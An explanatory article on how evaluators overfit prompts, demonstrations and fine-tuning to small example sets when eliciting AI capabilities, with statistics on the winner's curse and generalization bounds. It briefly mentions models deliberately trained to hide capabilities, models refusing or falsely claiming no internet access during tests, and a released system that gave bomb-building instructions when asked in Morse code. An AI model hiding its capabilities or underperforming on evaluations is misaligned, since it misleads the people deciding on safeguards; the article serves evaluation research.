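# Overfitting in capability elicitation from small sets of examples

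## Basic terms of capability elicitation and overfitting

Capability elicitation is the work an evaluator does on a trained AI model so that a test shows what the model can do. The evaluator may rewrite the instructions, add worked examples before the question, give the model tools, or train it a little further. Most of this work requires trying out changes on examples of the task. With few examples, the evaluator can end up with a setup that suits those examples and little else, which statisticians call overfitting. An overfitted setup scores well on the examples that shaped it and worse on new ones, so it can make a model look either more or less capable than it is.

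The models in question are mostly large language models, programs that take a written input (the prompt) and produce text in response.

### What a plain prompt can miss

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that an evaluator gives to a model and a rule for scoring its answers. Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses such tests. The company picks tasks that represent a kind of misuse, decides at what level of capability that misuse could happen, and sets a specific score to mark that level. While a model scores below that mark, the company can argue that the model lacks the capability and needs no special safeguards.

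The weak point of the argument is that a low score may mean either that the model cannot do the tasks or that nobody prompted it in the right way. METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists many failures that have little to do with ability. The model refuses on ethical grounds, or responds that it has no internet access when it does. It submits an answer without checking it, even though most of its budget is unused. Sometimes the evaluator's own software cuts off the task instructions. METR calls such failures spurious because a little training or a bug fix removes them, and the same fix works on nearly every other task.

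*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a behavior that was discovered only after the system's release. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) likewise note that people have elicited unsuspected capabilities from models long after those models first appeared.

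Better elicitation can improve a model's measured performance substantially. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research that equates the improvement with using five to twenty times more training compute. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites METR's results on certain agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps with tools. Changing the elicitation made much more difference on these tasks than changing the model version. On this view, a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation only describes how the model performed in one testing configuration.

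Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, since the model would only have to look the words up. If a suitable prompt exists but an auditor does not know it, the capability is *hidden* from that auditor. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes much the same distinction, using the terms competence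 and performance.

Greenblatt and colleagues call their definition informal and point out that, under it, showing that a model lacks a capability is hard, because a better prompt may remain untried. The definition also excludes capabilities that a short training run would easily elicit, which makes it too narrow for a model whose weights anyone can download. METR therefore considers a broader set of capabilities, those that someone could plausibly reach by further work on the model, including further training by a thief or an employee.

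### Why evaluators fit to examples, and why they have so few

An evaluator can't tell how well a prompt will work just by reading it. The practical approach is to run several versions on tasks with known answers and keep the best, or to let an algorithm adjust the prompt. Either way, the evaluator fits the prompt to a set of examples.

Evaluators have thousands of public questions for testing school subjects, but far fewer tasks for testing dangerous capabilities. In its early cyber tests, AISI (2024) used ten private "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a secret string of text. Experts wrote them so that AISI could be certain that no model had been trained on them. Each such task takes a specialist's time to write and loses much of its value once published. Methods of drawing out more dangerous behaviour can also be sensitive to share,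 as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes, so evaluators cannot simply pool their materials.

Running the tasks costs money too. In its guide *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, advises third-party evaluators to run several trials per item and warns that they will often be short of resources. Evaluators can stretch a small private collection of tasks by tuning on public ones and saving the private ones for the final score. METR suggests the public part of its own task suite as a starting point. Tuning on public tasks can introduce *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between the tasks used for tuning and the tasks that the score is meant to describe.

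An evaluator with ten tasks might tune on seven and score on three. One lucky success would then raise the final score by 33 percentage points.

### The gap and the gain

The *tuning set* is the set of items an evaluator uses to choose or fit the elicitation. METR calls it the dev set, and others call it the training or validation set. The *evaluation set*, also called the test set or held-out set, is the set of items the evaluator keeps aside and uses only for the reported score. *Leakage* occurs when information from the evaluation set reaches the person or program doing the fitting, so the set can no longer provide a score independent of the fitting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers tuning on the data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

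Write $S(p, D)$ for the model's average score on a set of items $D$ when the evaluator uses prompt $p$. Let $T$ be the tuning set, $E$ the evaluation set, $p_0$ a simple baseline prompt and $\hat{p}$ the fitted one. Then

$$\text{generalization gap} = S(\hat{p}, T) - S(\hat{p}, E)$$

$$\text{elicitation gain} = S(\hat{p}, E) - S(p_0, E)$$

The gap compares one prompt's performance on two sets of items, while the gain compares two prompts on the same items, which were not used for fitting. The definitions also apply if $\hat{p}$ stands for a trained model or a set of demonstrations instead of a prompt.

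An invented example shows how the two can differ. An evaluator has 20 tuning items and 50 evaluation items. She tries a plain prompt on both sets, then spends a week improving the prompt on the tuning items.

| | Tuning set (20 items) | Evaluation set (50 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 8 correct, 40% | 19 correct, 38% |
| Fitted prompt | 17 correct, 85% | 29 correct, 58% |

The generalization gap is 85 − 58 = 27 points and the elicitation gain is 58 − 38 = 20 points, both large. The week's work raised the score by 45 points on the tuning set but by only 20 on new items. An evaluator who took the gap as proof that the overfitted prompt was worthless would go back to one that solves 19 of the 50 new items instead of 29.

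Nobody fitted the baseline to either set, so its 2-point drop indicates how much harder the evaluation items happen to be, though only roughly, because there are so few items.

METR wanted to know how much its improvements to an agent's scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps) had helped. It measured this on a miscellaneous set of new tasks, because it had used the tasks in its main suite to guide the improvements.

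### Two directions of error

If the evaluator in the example reports 85%, the report overstates the model's performance on new items by 27 points. This is the familiar harm from overfitting. Measuring performance on a held-out evaluation set avoids it, provided that no information from that set leaks into the elicitation process.

Reporting the score on separate evaluation items keeps overfitting from inflating the result, but overfitting can still make the result too low. Suppose the evaluator tunes for another week and ends with a prompt that lets the model solve 19 of the 20 tuning items but only 15 of the 50 evaluation items. Perhaps most of the tuning items had short numerical answers, and the prompt now tells the model to reply only with a number. The evaluator reports the evaluation score, 30%. This is a fair measure of how the model performs with that prompt, but it understates what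 the model can do, because the model scored 38% on the same items with the plain prompt and 58% with last week's prompt. The elicitation gain is now −8 percentage points. Evaluators call a result *under-elicitation* when it is below what the model could do with reasonable further effort, and in this case overfitting caused it.

METR's guidelines treat a much higher score on the dev set than on the test set as a warning sign. An evaluator who suspects overfitting should ideally also test a somewhat less fitted agent, to see whether the fitting is actively lowering the test score. Some failures tempt people to overfit because they are easy to fix on any particular task, though no fix works on all tasks. METR calls these tradeoffs. For example, a browsing tool might garble one website. This looks like a bug, and a programmer could add special code for that site, but the code would help with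 that site only. METR therefore wants evaluators to count the failure as a shortcoming of the agent. METR based this sorting of failures on experience and describes it as reasoned guesswork that it has not confirmed by experiment.

Whether it is worse to overstate or understate a capability depends on how the score is used. A developer who overstates a dangerous capability may delay or restrict a model unnecessarily, but one who understates it may release the model without safeguards. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that this second error could lead to catastrophic deployment decisions, so it is the more dangerous one, and guarding only against inflated scores does not prevent it.

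### Contamination and teaching

*Contamination*, the presence of test items or their solutions in the model's training data, also inflates scores and is easy to confusе with overfitted elicitation. Whoever trained the model causes it, usually by accident, before the evaluator writes any prompts. The generalization gap may not reveal it. If the model was trained on all 70 items, its score can be too high on both sets, with either the plain prompt or the fitted one.

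Contamination and overfitting call for different precautions. Private items, such as AISI's ten challenges, protect against contamination, but an evaluator can overfit a prompt to them as easily as to public ones. Holding items back from tuning protects against an overfitted prompt, but doesn't help if the model has already seen those items. METR treats memorized solutions as a separate problem and asks for specific evidence before evaluators discard a high-scoring task, such as long verbatim quotations from an existing solution, or a finished program written straight out on a task that normally takes several rounds of debugging.

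Teaching is harder to separate from elicitation. If a prompt contains French–English dictionary entries for only the twenty words in the tuning set, the model will translate those words perfectly and others no better than before. This is overfitting, and the gap between the tuning and evaluation scores reveals it. If the prompt contains the whole dictionary, the model does well on both sets, so the gain is large and the gap is close to zero. But this result doesn't show whether the model could translate French without the dictionary, because an evaluation set can't detect that the prompt supplied the ability.

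Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, work on this problem for fine-tuning, that is, further training of the model's weights (the numbers inside it that training sets). They point out that a model with a latent capability and a model with none can start from identical scores, and that both can improve with more data. Their proposal is to measure how much usable information the model takes from the training examples. Show the model $n$ examples one at a time. Before each update, record the loss $\ell$, which is high when the model gave the right answer a low probability. Add up these losses, then subtract what the final model would be expected to lose on $n$ new examples:

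$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model just before it trains on example $i$, with input $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, and $\theta^*$ is the model at the end of training. The result, excess description length, measures only the learning that carries over to new examples. If the answers in the training set are random, the model may memorize them all and still do no better on new examples, so excess description length is about zero.

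The framework also explains why a single example can help so much. "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct answers, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model may be able to give all of them but have no way to tell which the evaluator wants. One demonstration shows which kind of answer is wanted, without supplying any arithmetic. If a task had eight equally likely readings and one example ruled out seven, the example would remove three bits of uncertainty about the task, since $\log_2 8 = 3$.

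Donoway and colleagues offer these as toy cases, but experiments support the same conclusion. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level, in many cases a few bits in one example. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only a few good demonstrations to recover capabilities they had deliberately hidden. Fitting to a handful of examples is therefore worth trying, and a sharp improvement on held-out items after very little training is some evidence that the model already had the capability.

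### Four ways of fitting

Evaluators fit a model to examples in four main ways, which differ in what the fitting can change.

| Way of fitting | What the fitting changes | Model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Which demonstrations (worked examples with good answers) stand in the prompt, and in what order | Unchanged |
| Prompt optimization | The wording of the instructions, through an automatic search | Unchanged |
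| Prompt tuning | A *soft prompt*: trainable vectors, or lists of numbers, placed before the input | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning | The weights themselves, all or some of them | Changed |

Even the most limited of these methods allows many options. An evaluator who picks and orders four demonstrations from 20 candidates can choose from 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 prompts. A soft prompt of 20 vectors, in a model whose vectors have 4,096 components, has 81,920 adjustable numbers, and full fine-tuning of a large model adjusts billions. Anyone who can send a model questions can change its demonstrations and wording, while soft prompts and fine-tuning require access to the model's internals or a training service from its developer.

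## Why the best prompt on a few items scores too high

An evaluator who tries several prompts on the same few items and reports the best score will usually report too high a number, even if she never trains the model. Every score on a small set is partly luck, and the prompt with the best score has probably had more luck than the rest. Statisticians call this upward bias the *winner's curse*. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives the example of researchers who test several treatments and want to know how well the most successful one works.

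The curse affects every method that keeps the best of several candidates, whether these are prompts, sets of demonstrations or fine-tuning checkpoints. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) stresses that the curse does not depend on training. Someone who only compares prompt wordings is still choosing a setting by its score on labeled data, as an engineer does when tuning a conventional machine-learning model.

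### Twenty prompts of equal quality

Suppose an evaluator has 20 prompts, and with each of them the model would answer exactly half of an unlimited supply of items correctly. She tries all 20 on the same 30 items. The standard error of a score, which is the typical distance between the score on a sample and the true accuracy, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} = 0.091$$

or 9.1 percentage points. A prompt that should get 15 items right will often get 12 or 18.

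If the 20 scores behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. With a standard error of 9.1 percentage points, that is about 17 points above the mean of 50%, so the top prompt scores about 67%, or 20 correct answers out of 30. It is no better than the other 19 prompts, and its score on new items will drop back to about 50%.

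The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is 1.03 for 4 prompts, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Trying 1,000 equally good prompts instead of 20 would raise the inflation on 30 items from 17 points to about 30. Adding items helps more than cutting candidates. With 300 items, the best of 20 prompts would score only about 5 points too high.

Real prompts differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and $e$ the standard error of a score. If the errors are independent, then on average the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average prompt is

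$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

With $s$ = 5 points and $e$ = 9.1 points, this is 23%. The best of 20 such prompts would score about 19 points above the average, but its true lead would be only about 4.5 points. It is still a sensible choice because it is probably better than most of the others, but its score would be about 15 points too high.

A single rewrite can also mislead an evaluator who keeps it only when it beats the current prompt. If the rewrite is truly worse by one standard error of the measured difference, it will still win about 16% of the time, and the evaluator will adopt a worse prompt. Hu and Tang calculate that in those cases the measured gain is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, so the rewrite appears to be a small improvement.

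### Prompts that fail on the same items

The calculation that gave 17 points in the example treated the prompts' errors as independent. In practice, two prompts for the same model tend to succeed and fail on many of the same items, so one is less likely to score far above the other by chance.

In a variant of the example, the model solves 12 of the 30 items with any prompt and fails another 12 with any prompt. Only the remaining 6 depend on the wording, and each prompt has an even chance of getting each of them right. Every prompt still has an expected score of 50%, but the best of the 20 will get about 5 of the 6 right, for a total of about 17 out of 30, or 57%. The inflation falls from 17 percentage points to about 7. If all 20 prompts produced identical answers, choosing among them would add no inflation.

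The sample as a whole may still be easier or harder than usual. That moves all 20 scores together, so it doesn't affect which prompt wins, and it averages out to zero over many samples. Hu and Tang split the error of a measured gain into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each candidate. Only the specific part contributes to the winner's curse, and it made up roughly 44% to 60% of the variance in their experiments. For equally good candidates, that would make the inflation about a quarter to a third smaller than calculated for independent errors.

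### The inflation in experiments

In Hu and Tang's main experiment, small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model saw the current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions. The program kept the best version if it beat the current one on a selection set that stayed the same in every round. The researchers then tested the final instruction on 600 items that had not been used in the process.

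With 16 selection items, the final instruction's score on those items exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and task. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The starkest case was Banking77, where the model sorts bank customers' questions by topic. Over the rounds, the score on the 16 selection items rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, well within the noise.

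Hu and Tang planned these comparisons before running them, which makes the result more convincing. They also found inflated selection scores in two existing programs for automatic prompt optimization. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 new items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

An evaluator can also run into the winner's curse when she searches for prompts on one set of items and tries her whole shortlist on a separate evaluation set. If she then reports the top score, she has used the evaluation set to choose a prompt, which is a form of leakage. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The top score was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value.

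That range probably overstates the curse, because the reference is a nearly equal-weighted average over the whole shortlist, and the winner may really be better than that average. A closer comparison is to choose the prompt in the same way on one half of the evaluation items, score it on the other half, and average over repeated splits. The resulting scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the top score. Even an error this small can change a conclusion. In one test of GLM-4 on mathematics, the winner's own score was 25.7%, just above the default prompt's 25.5%, but when choosing and scoring used separate halves, the score was 24.5%, below the default.

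### Picking the wrong prompt

Noise on a small tuning set can also cause under-elicitation, by making an evaluator pick a prompt that is worse than another she has already tried.

Ji (2026) gives a clear case in *More Debate, Same Evidence*. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, instructed to act as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, jointly judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. An automatic search used a development set of 24 items to rewrite the skeptic's instructions in one version and the domain expert's in another. Ji then tested the rewritten instructions on 120 held-out items.

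| Instructions | Development set (24 items) | Held-out set (120 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 53.33% |
| Skeptic rewritten | 66.7% | 59.17% |
| Domain expert rewritten | 66.7% | 50.83% |

Both rewrites got 16 of the 24 development items right, one more than the original instructions. On the held-out items they differed by 8.34 points, and the domain expert's rewrite did worse than the original. Someone with only the development scores had no basis for choosing between the two rewrites. Each development item is worth 4.2 points, and the standard error of a score of 16 out of 24 is almost 10 points.

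The original instructions, which nobody had fitted to either set, also scored about 9 points higher on the development items. Those items were probably easier, so the raw gap would exaggerate the overfitting of both rewrites.

The 59.17% is also subject to the winner's curse, because it was the best held-out result among seven alternatives to the original. Ji calculated that a gain this large would be fairly unlikely by chance for a single alternative (p = 0.016), but correcting for all seven raises the p-value to about 0.11. Repeated runs of the unchanged original also varied by about 3.3 points. A second set of 120 items showed a gain of 5 points, which supports the skeptic's rewrite, and Ji calls the result promising but exploratory. The alternatives also shared many errors, with 49 of the 120 items answered wrongly under the original and all seven alternatives.

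Hu and Tang's experiment shows the same loss on a larger scale. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the type of answer they call for, the smallest model's instructions gained 13.7 points of held-out accuracy when the program selected them on 16 items and 24.2 points when it selected them on 256. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, the larger selection set made no clear difference, perhaps because no rewriting method gained more than about 3 points.

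### A guarantee from counting the candidates

The expected inflation is an average, so an unlucky evaluator may face more. A generalization bound limits the inflation with a stated probability. For that probability, the simplest bound for prompts depends only on the number of candidate prompts and the number of items.

Start with one prompt $p$ that the evaluator fixed before seeing any of the $n$ tuning items. Let $A(p)$ be its true accuracy and $S(p, T)$ its score on the tuning set, as before. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits the chance that the score is too high by $\varepsilon$ or more:

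$$\Pr[S(p,T) - A(p) \ge \varepsilon] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Now let there be $K$ prompts. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. The chance that any of the $K$ scores is too high by $\varepsilon$ or more is therefore at most $K e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Set this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$:

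$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, no score among the $K$ exceeds the prompt's true accuracy by more than this margin. The guarantee covers the winner because it covers every candidate. At 95% confidence ($\delta$ = 0.05), the margins are:

| Number of candidates | Margin on 30 items | Margin on 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 22 points | 7 points |
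| 20 | 32 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 41 points | 13 points |
| 1,000,000 | 53 points | 17 points |

Even a single prompt has a margin of 22 points on 30 items, so much of the uncertainty comes from the small sample rather than the search. Going from one prompt to 1,000 adds 19 points. Because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of prompts, going from 1,000 to a million adds only 12 more.

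For 20 prompts, the margin of 32 points is much larger than the average inflation of 17 because the bound must hold in 95% of cases, for any true accuracies and any pattern of shared errors. When candidates err on the same items, the union bound counts nearly the same chance error many times. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that, under an assumption about how image classifiers share errors, researchers could test 100 million of them on the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, without overfitting. Zrnic and Fithian offer a correction for the winner's score that allows any dependence between candidates and adapts to the strength of the selection bias.

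The formula also requires the evaluator to list the $K$ candidates before seeing the items. A program that reads the model's failures and then writes a new prompt breaks this condition. A safe value of $K$ then counts every prompt the program could have written, not only those it tried. For prompts of $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, that count is $V^L$, so $\ln K$ becomes $L \ln V$.

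With a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens and a prompt of 10 tokens, the margin on 30 items is 136 points. This bound is *vacuous* because a score can't be more than 100 points too high. Reducing the margin to 10 points would require more than 5,500 items.

In this formula, the number of items must grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove upper and lower limits on the number of items that both grow in this proportion, ignoring some smaller terms. They conclude that a prompt's performance carries over to new items only if the number of items exceeds the length of the prompt. This is too crude as a practical rule, because a person may write a 200-word prompt without looking at any tuning items, and the length of that prompt is not evidence of overfitting.

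### Replacing the count with a probability

The union bound gives each of the $K$ prompts an equal share, $\delta / K$, of the tolerated failure probability. The shares need not be equal. An evaluator can give a larger share to prompts that she considers plausible and a tiny one to strings of nonsense, provided that she fixes the shares before seeing the items and that they add up to no more than $\delta$. Let $P(p)$ be the fraction that goes to prompt $p$. The same derivation gives

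$$\varepsilon(p) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(p)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If $P(p) = 1/K$ for every prompt, this is the earlier formula. Otherwise the margin depends on which prompt scores highest, and it is smaller for a more plausible prompt.

This is a simple case of a *PAC-Bayes bound* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), and the distribution $P$ is the *prior*. General PAC-Bayes bounds also cover methods that choose a prompt at random. They replace $\ln(1/P(p))$ with a measure of how far the distribution of chosen prompts is from the prior. For a single chosen prompt, that measure equals $\ln(1/P(p))$, and the other terms are slightly larger than in the simple case.

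Language models provide a convenient prior because they assign a probability to any piece of text. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used LLaMA-7B as the prior for image classifiers built on CLIP, which matches pictures to written descriptions. The prompts were descriptions of the classes, such as "This is a dog". Handwritten prompts had an error of 25.6% on ImageNet test images. The PAC-Bayes upper bound on this error was 31.9%, compared with 44.8% for the bound that counts all possible prompts.

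Akinwande and colleagues also ran a search that tried every token in CLIP's vocabulary at each position and kept the one with the lowest training error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the prompts it found had a training error of 2.3% and a test error of 2.8%. When the researchers gave some training images random labels, the search could not fit them, and training and test accuracy fell together. Short text prompts apparently give the search too little freedom to memorize thousands of arbitrary labels.

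But those results used large training sets. With only 20 images per class, 200 in all, the same search on CIFAR-10 reached a training error of 2.0% and a test error of 13.8%. The PAC-Bayes bound on test error was 63.4%, and the bound from counting prompts was a meaningless 167.5%. All these bounds assume that CLIP never trained on the images used to choose the prompts, and Akinwande and colleagues could not check this.

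Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get better bounds from small samples. Their task was to decide whether comments from the ETHOS dataset were hate speech, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their main change was to the prior. They gave the language model a short text saying that a prompt for classifying hate speech would follow, then used the probability it assigned to each candidate prompt as the prior. This introduction makes a sensible question about hate speech much more probable. They called this the informative prior and compared it with an empty one, which had no introduction.

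They also had the search pick the prompt with the lowest bound instead of the lowest training error, which is the usual criterion. An improbable prompt therefore needed fewer errors than a probable one to be picked. The search tested some prompts on more items than others, so the last column here uses their recalculation of each bound for 160 items, at 90% confidence.

| Prompt | Training error | Test error | Bound for 160 items |
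|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, informative prior | 17.5% | 14.5% | 64.4% |
| Optimized for accuracy, informative prior | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |
| Optimized for the bound, empty prior | 13.3% | 14.9% | 73.4% |
| Optimized for the bound, informative prior | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |

The search for accuracy produced a long question listing religion, ethnicity and other characteristics. This prompt cut the training error to 8.7%, but on new comments it was only 0.4 points better than the handwritten one. Optimizing for the bound with the informative prior produced "Is this hate speech?", which had a lower test error than training error.

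The language model gave the short question a probability of about one in 37 million, so the question's margin was like that of a winner chosen from 37 million equally likely candidates. For the long question, the equivalent number of candidates has 37 digits.

### What a loose bound is worth

A guarantee that the error is at most 46.8% is hardly useful when the measured test error is 11.2% and guessing at random on a yes-or-no task would give 50%. The 46.8% figure is also uncertain, because the formula that Madras and colleagues print gives about 61% for this prompt with 160 items. It gives 46.8% only if its last term is counted once instead of twice.

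An evaluator can get a better guarantee by holding items back. Suppose she searched on 80 of the 160 comments and tested only the final prompt on the other 80. Because she would be testing a single prompt chosen in advance, the margin would be 12 points at the same 90% confidence. If the prompt got 13% of those 80 comments wrong, she could report an error of at most 25%. However, the search would use half as many items, so it might find a worse prompt.

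A loose bound may still be useful inside the search, as a penalty on odd prompts that happen to fit the tuning items. The drop in test error from 14.1% to 11.2% suggests this. But Madras and colleagues report that the 95% confidence intervals of all their test errors overlap, and they ran the comparison on only one dataset, so the benefit may be due to chance.

A loose bound is also a poor reason to reject a method. In the experiment with 200 CIFAR-10 images, Akinwande and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's internal representation of the images. Its bound was much looser than that of the prompts found by search (259% versus 63.4%), but its test error was lower (3.8% versus 13.8%).

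## What few-shot demonstrations fit when no weights change

In a few-shot prompt, the evaluator chooses the demonstrations that come before the question, their order, and their format, which includes the field names, separators and line breaks around them. The model reads the prompt from left to right and continues it with an answer. Its weights don't change, so any fitting happens earlier, when the evaluator makes these choices.

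If she draws eight demonstrations at random, shuffles them and uses that one prompt on her evaluation items, she has fitted nothing to a score. The draw may be lucky or unlucky, but the result has no upward bias. Fitting begins when she tries other demonstrations, orders or formats and keeps whichever scores best, because the winner's curse then biases that score upward.

A pool of 32 labeled examples contains 10,518,300 sets of eight, each with 40,320 possible orders, which makes about 424 billion prompts in a single format. A program that keeps swapping demonstrations based on the scores could select any of them. On 30 tuning items, the 95% bound based on the number of candidates gives a margin of 70 points, compared with 32 for the best of 20 prompts drawn at random.

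### Scoring without letting the model copy

The demonstrations are the training items of a few-shot prompt, but a model's score on them means very little. When a test question repeats a demonstration, the model can copy the answer from the prompt, so it could score 100% without being able to do the task.

Models readily copy answers from their prompts, even when those answers are wrong. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 complete facts such as a person's birthplace after four solved examples. The 2.7-billion-parameter version repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although one of them was correct only 24.7% of the time.

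*Leave-one-out scoring* prevents the model from copying the answer from the prompt. The evaluator removes one labeled example, builds the prompt from the rest, asks the model about the removed example, and repeats this for each example. Suppose she has four film reviews and wants to choose between two prompt formats.

| Review in question | Reviews in the prompt | Probability of the right answer, format A | Probability of the right answer, format B |
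|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (positive) | 2, 3, 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 (negative) | 1, 3, 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 (positive) | 1, 2, 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 (negative) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both formats get three of the four reviews right, so they tie on accuracy. The average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the right answer, is 0.40 for format A and 0.61 for format B. Lower is better, so she picks A.

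The method tests prompts with three demonstrations, but the final prompt will have four, so it is a better test of the format than of a particular set or order of demonstrations. Removing an example also unbalances the labels. Without review 1, the prompt has one positive and two negative reviews, so a model that favors the more common label will lean toward the wrong answer.

### Few-shot scores that relied on many examples

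Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that researchers often reported "few-shot" results after choosing the prompt on a large held-out set. The wording of a prompt with five demonstrations might have been chosen using hundreds of other labeled examples. Perez and colleagues asked how well prompt selection works when only those five are available.

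"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested how well leave-one-out scoring selects prompt wordings. It covered nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, and 41 kinds of fact, with about 12 candidate wordings for each kind. It averaged over all 120 orders of the five demonstrations to keep order from affecting the comparison. The selected wordings were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. With the largest GPT-3, leave-one-out scoring found the best wording 21% of the time, against 9% for a random pick.

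Selection was also unreliable. In about 27% of cases, it lowered accuracy by around 13% compared with an average wording. Going from 5 examples to 40 brought no consistent improvement in the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

The shortfall of 5 to 7 points is probably somewhat too large. The best wording was the one with the highest test accuracy, and each wording was tested on only 120 items per kind of fact, so luck likely inflated the best wording's score (the winner's curse). The comparison with an average wording doesn't have this problem.

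Perez and colleagues found the same pattern in ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 examples. With the settings that scored best on large validation sets, ADAPET averaged 77.2 across eight language tasks. When they chose the settings by cross-validation, which works like leave-one-out but can hold out several examples at a time, the average was 73.0, below two earlier methods that ADAPET had seemed to beat.

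Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) cites this work as a warning for safety testing, but the warning applies mainly to claims about how much a model can learn from a few examples. An evaluator measuring a model's best performance can use as many examples as are available to choose the prompt, provided that she scores the prompt on different examples.

### Labels, order and format

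A model can pick up features of the demonstrations that have nothing to do with the task. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 four film reviews with their labels, then counted how often it called new reviews positive. It favored the more common label, and the last label even more. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On a task with 14 topics, a single demonstration lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated the topic it had been shown.

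A prompt that fits a small tuning set can do worse on other data. Suppose eight of ten tuning reviews are positive. A prompt that ends with positive demonstrations might make the model answer "positive" every time and score 80%, but the same prompt would score 50% on a balanced evaluation set. Similarly, if every demonstration has a one-line answer, the model may answer in one line too, which suits easy tuning items but hurts performance on problems that need several steps.

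Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no labeled data. In a sentiment task, they replaced the review with the meaningless text "N/A" and recorded the probability the model assigned to each label, which for one prompt was 61.8% for positive. They divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". If the model assigns a real review a 58% probability of being positive, the adjusted scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, which suggests that many low scores had come from the prompt and not from a lack of ability. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

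Label bias also helps explain why the order of demonstrations matters so much. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, the same as guessing. Most of the failing prompts made the model choose one label far too often.

An order of demonstrations that worked well for one model could work badly for another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 and found a correlation of only 0.05 between the rankings. They also chose orders without labeled data, by having the model generate sample inputs and preferring orders that led to a varied mix of predicted labels. This improved scores by a relative 13% over 11 tasks.

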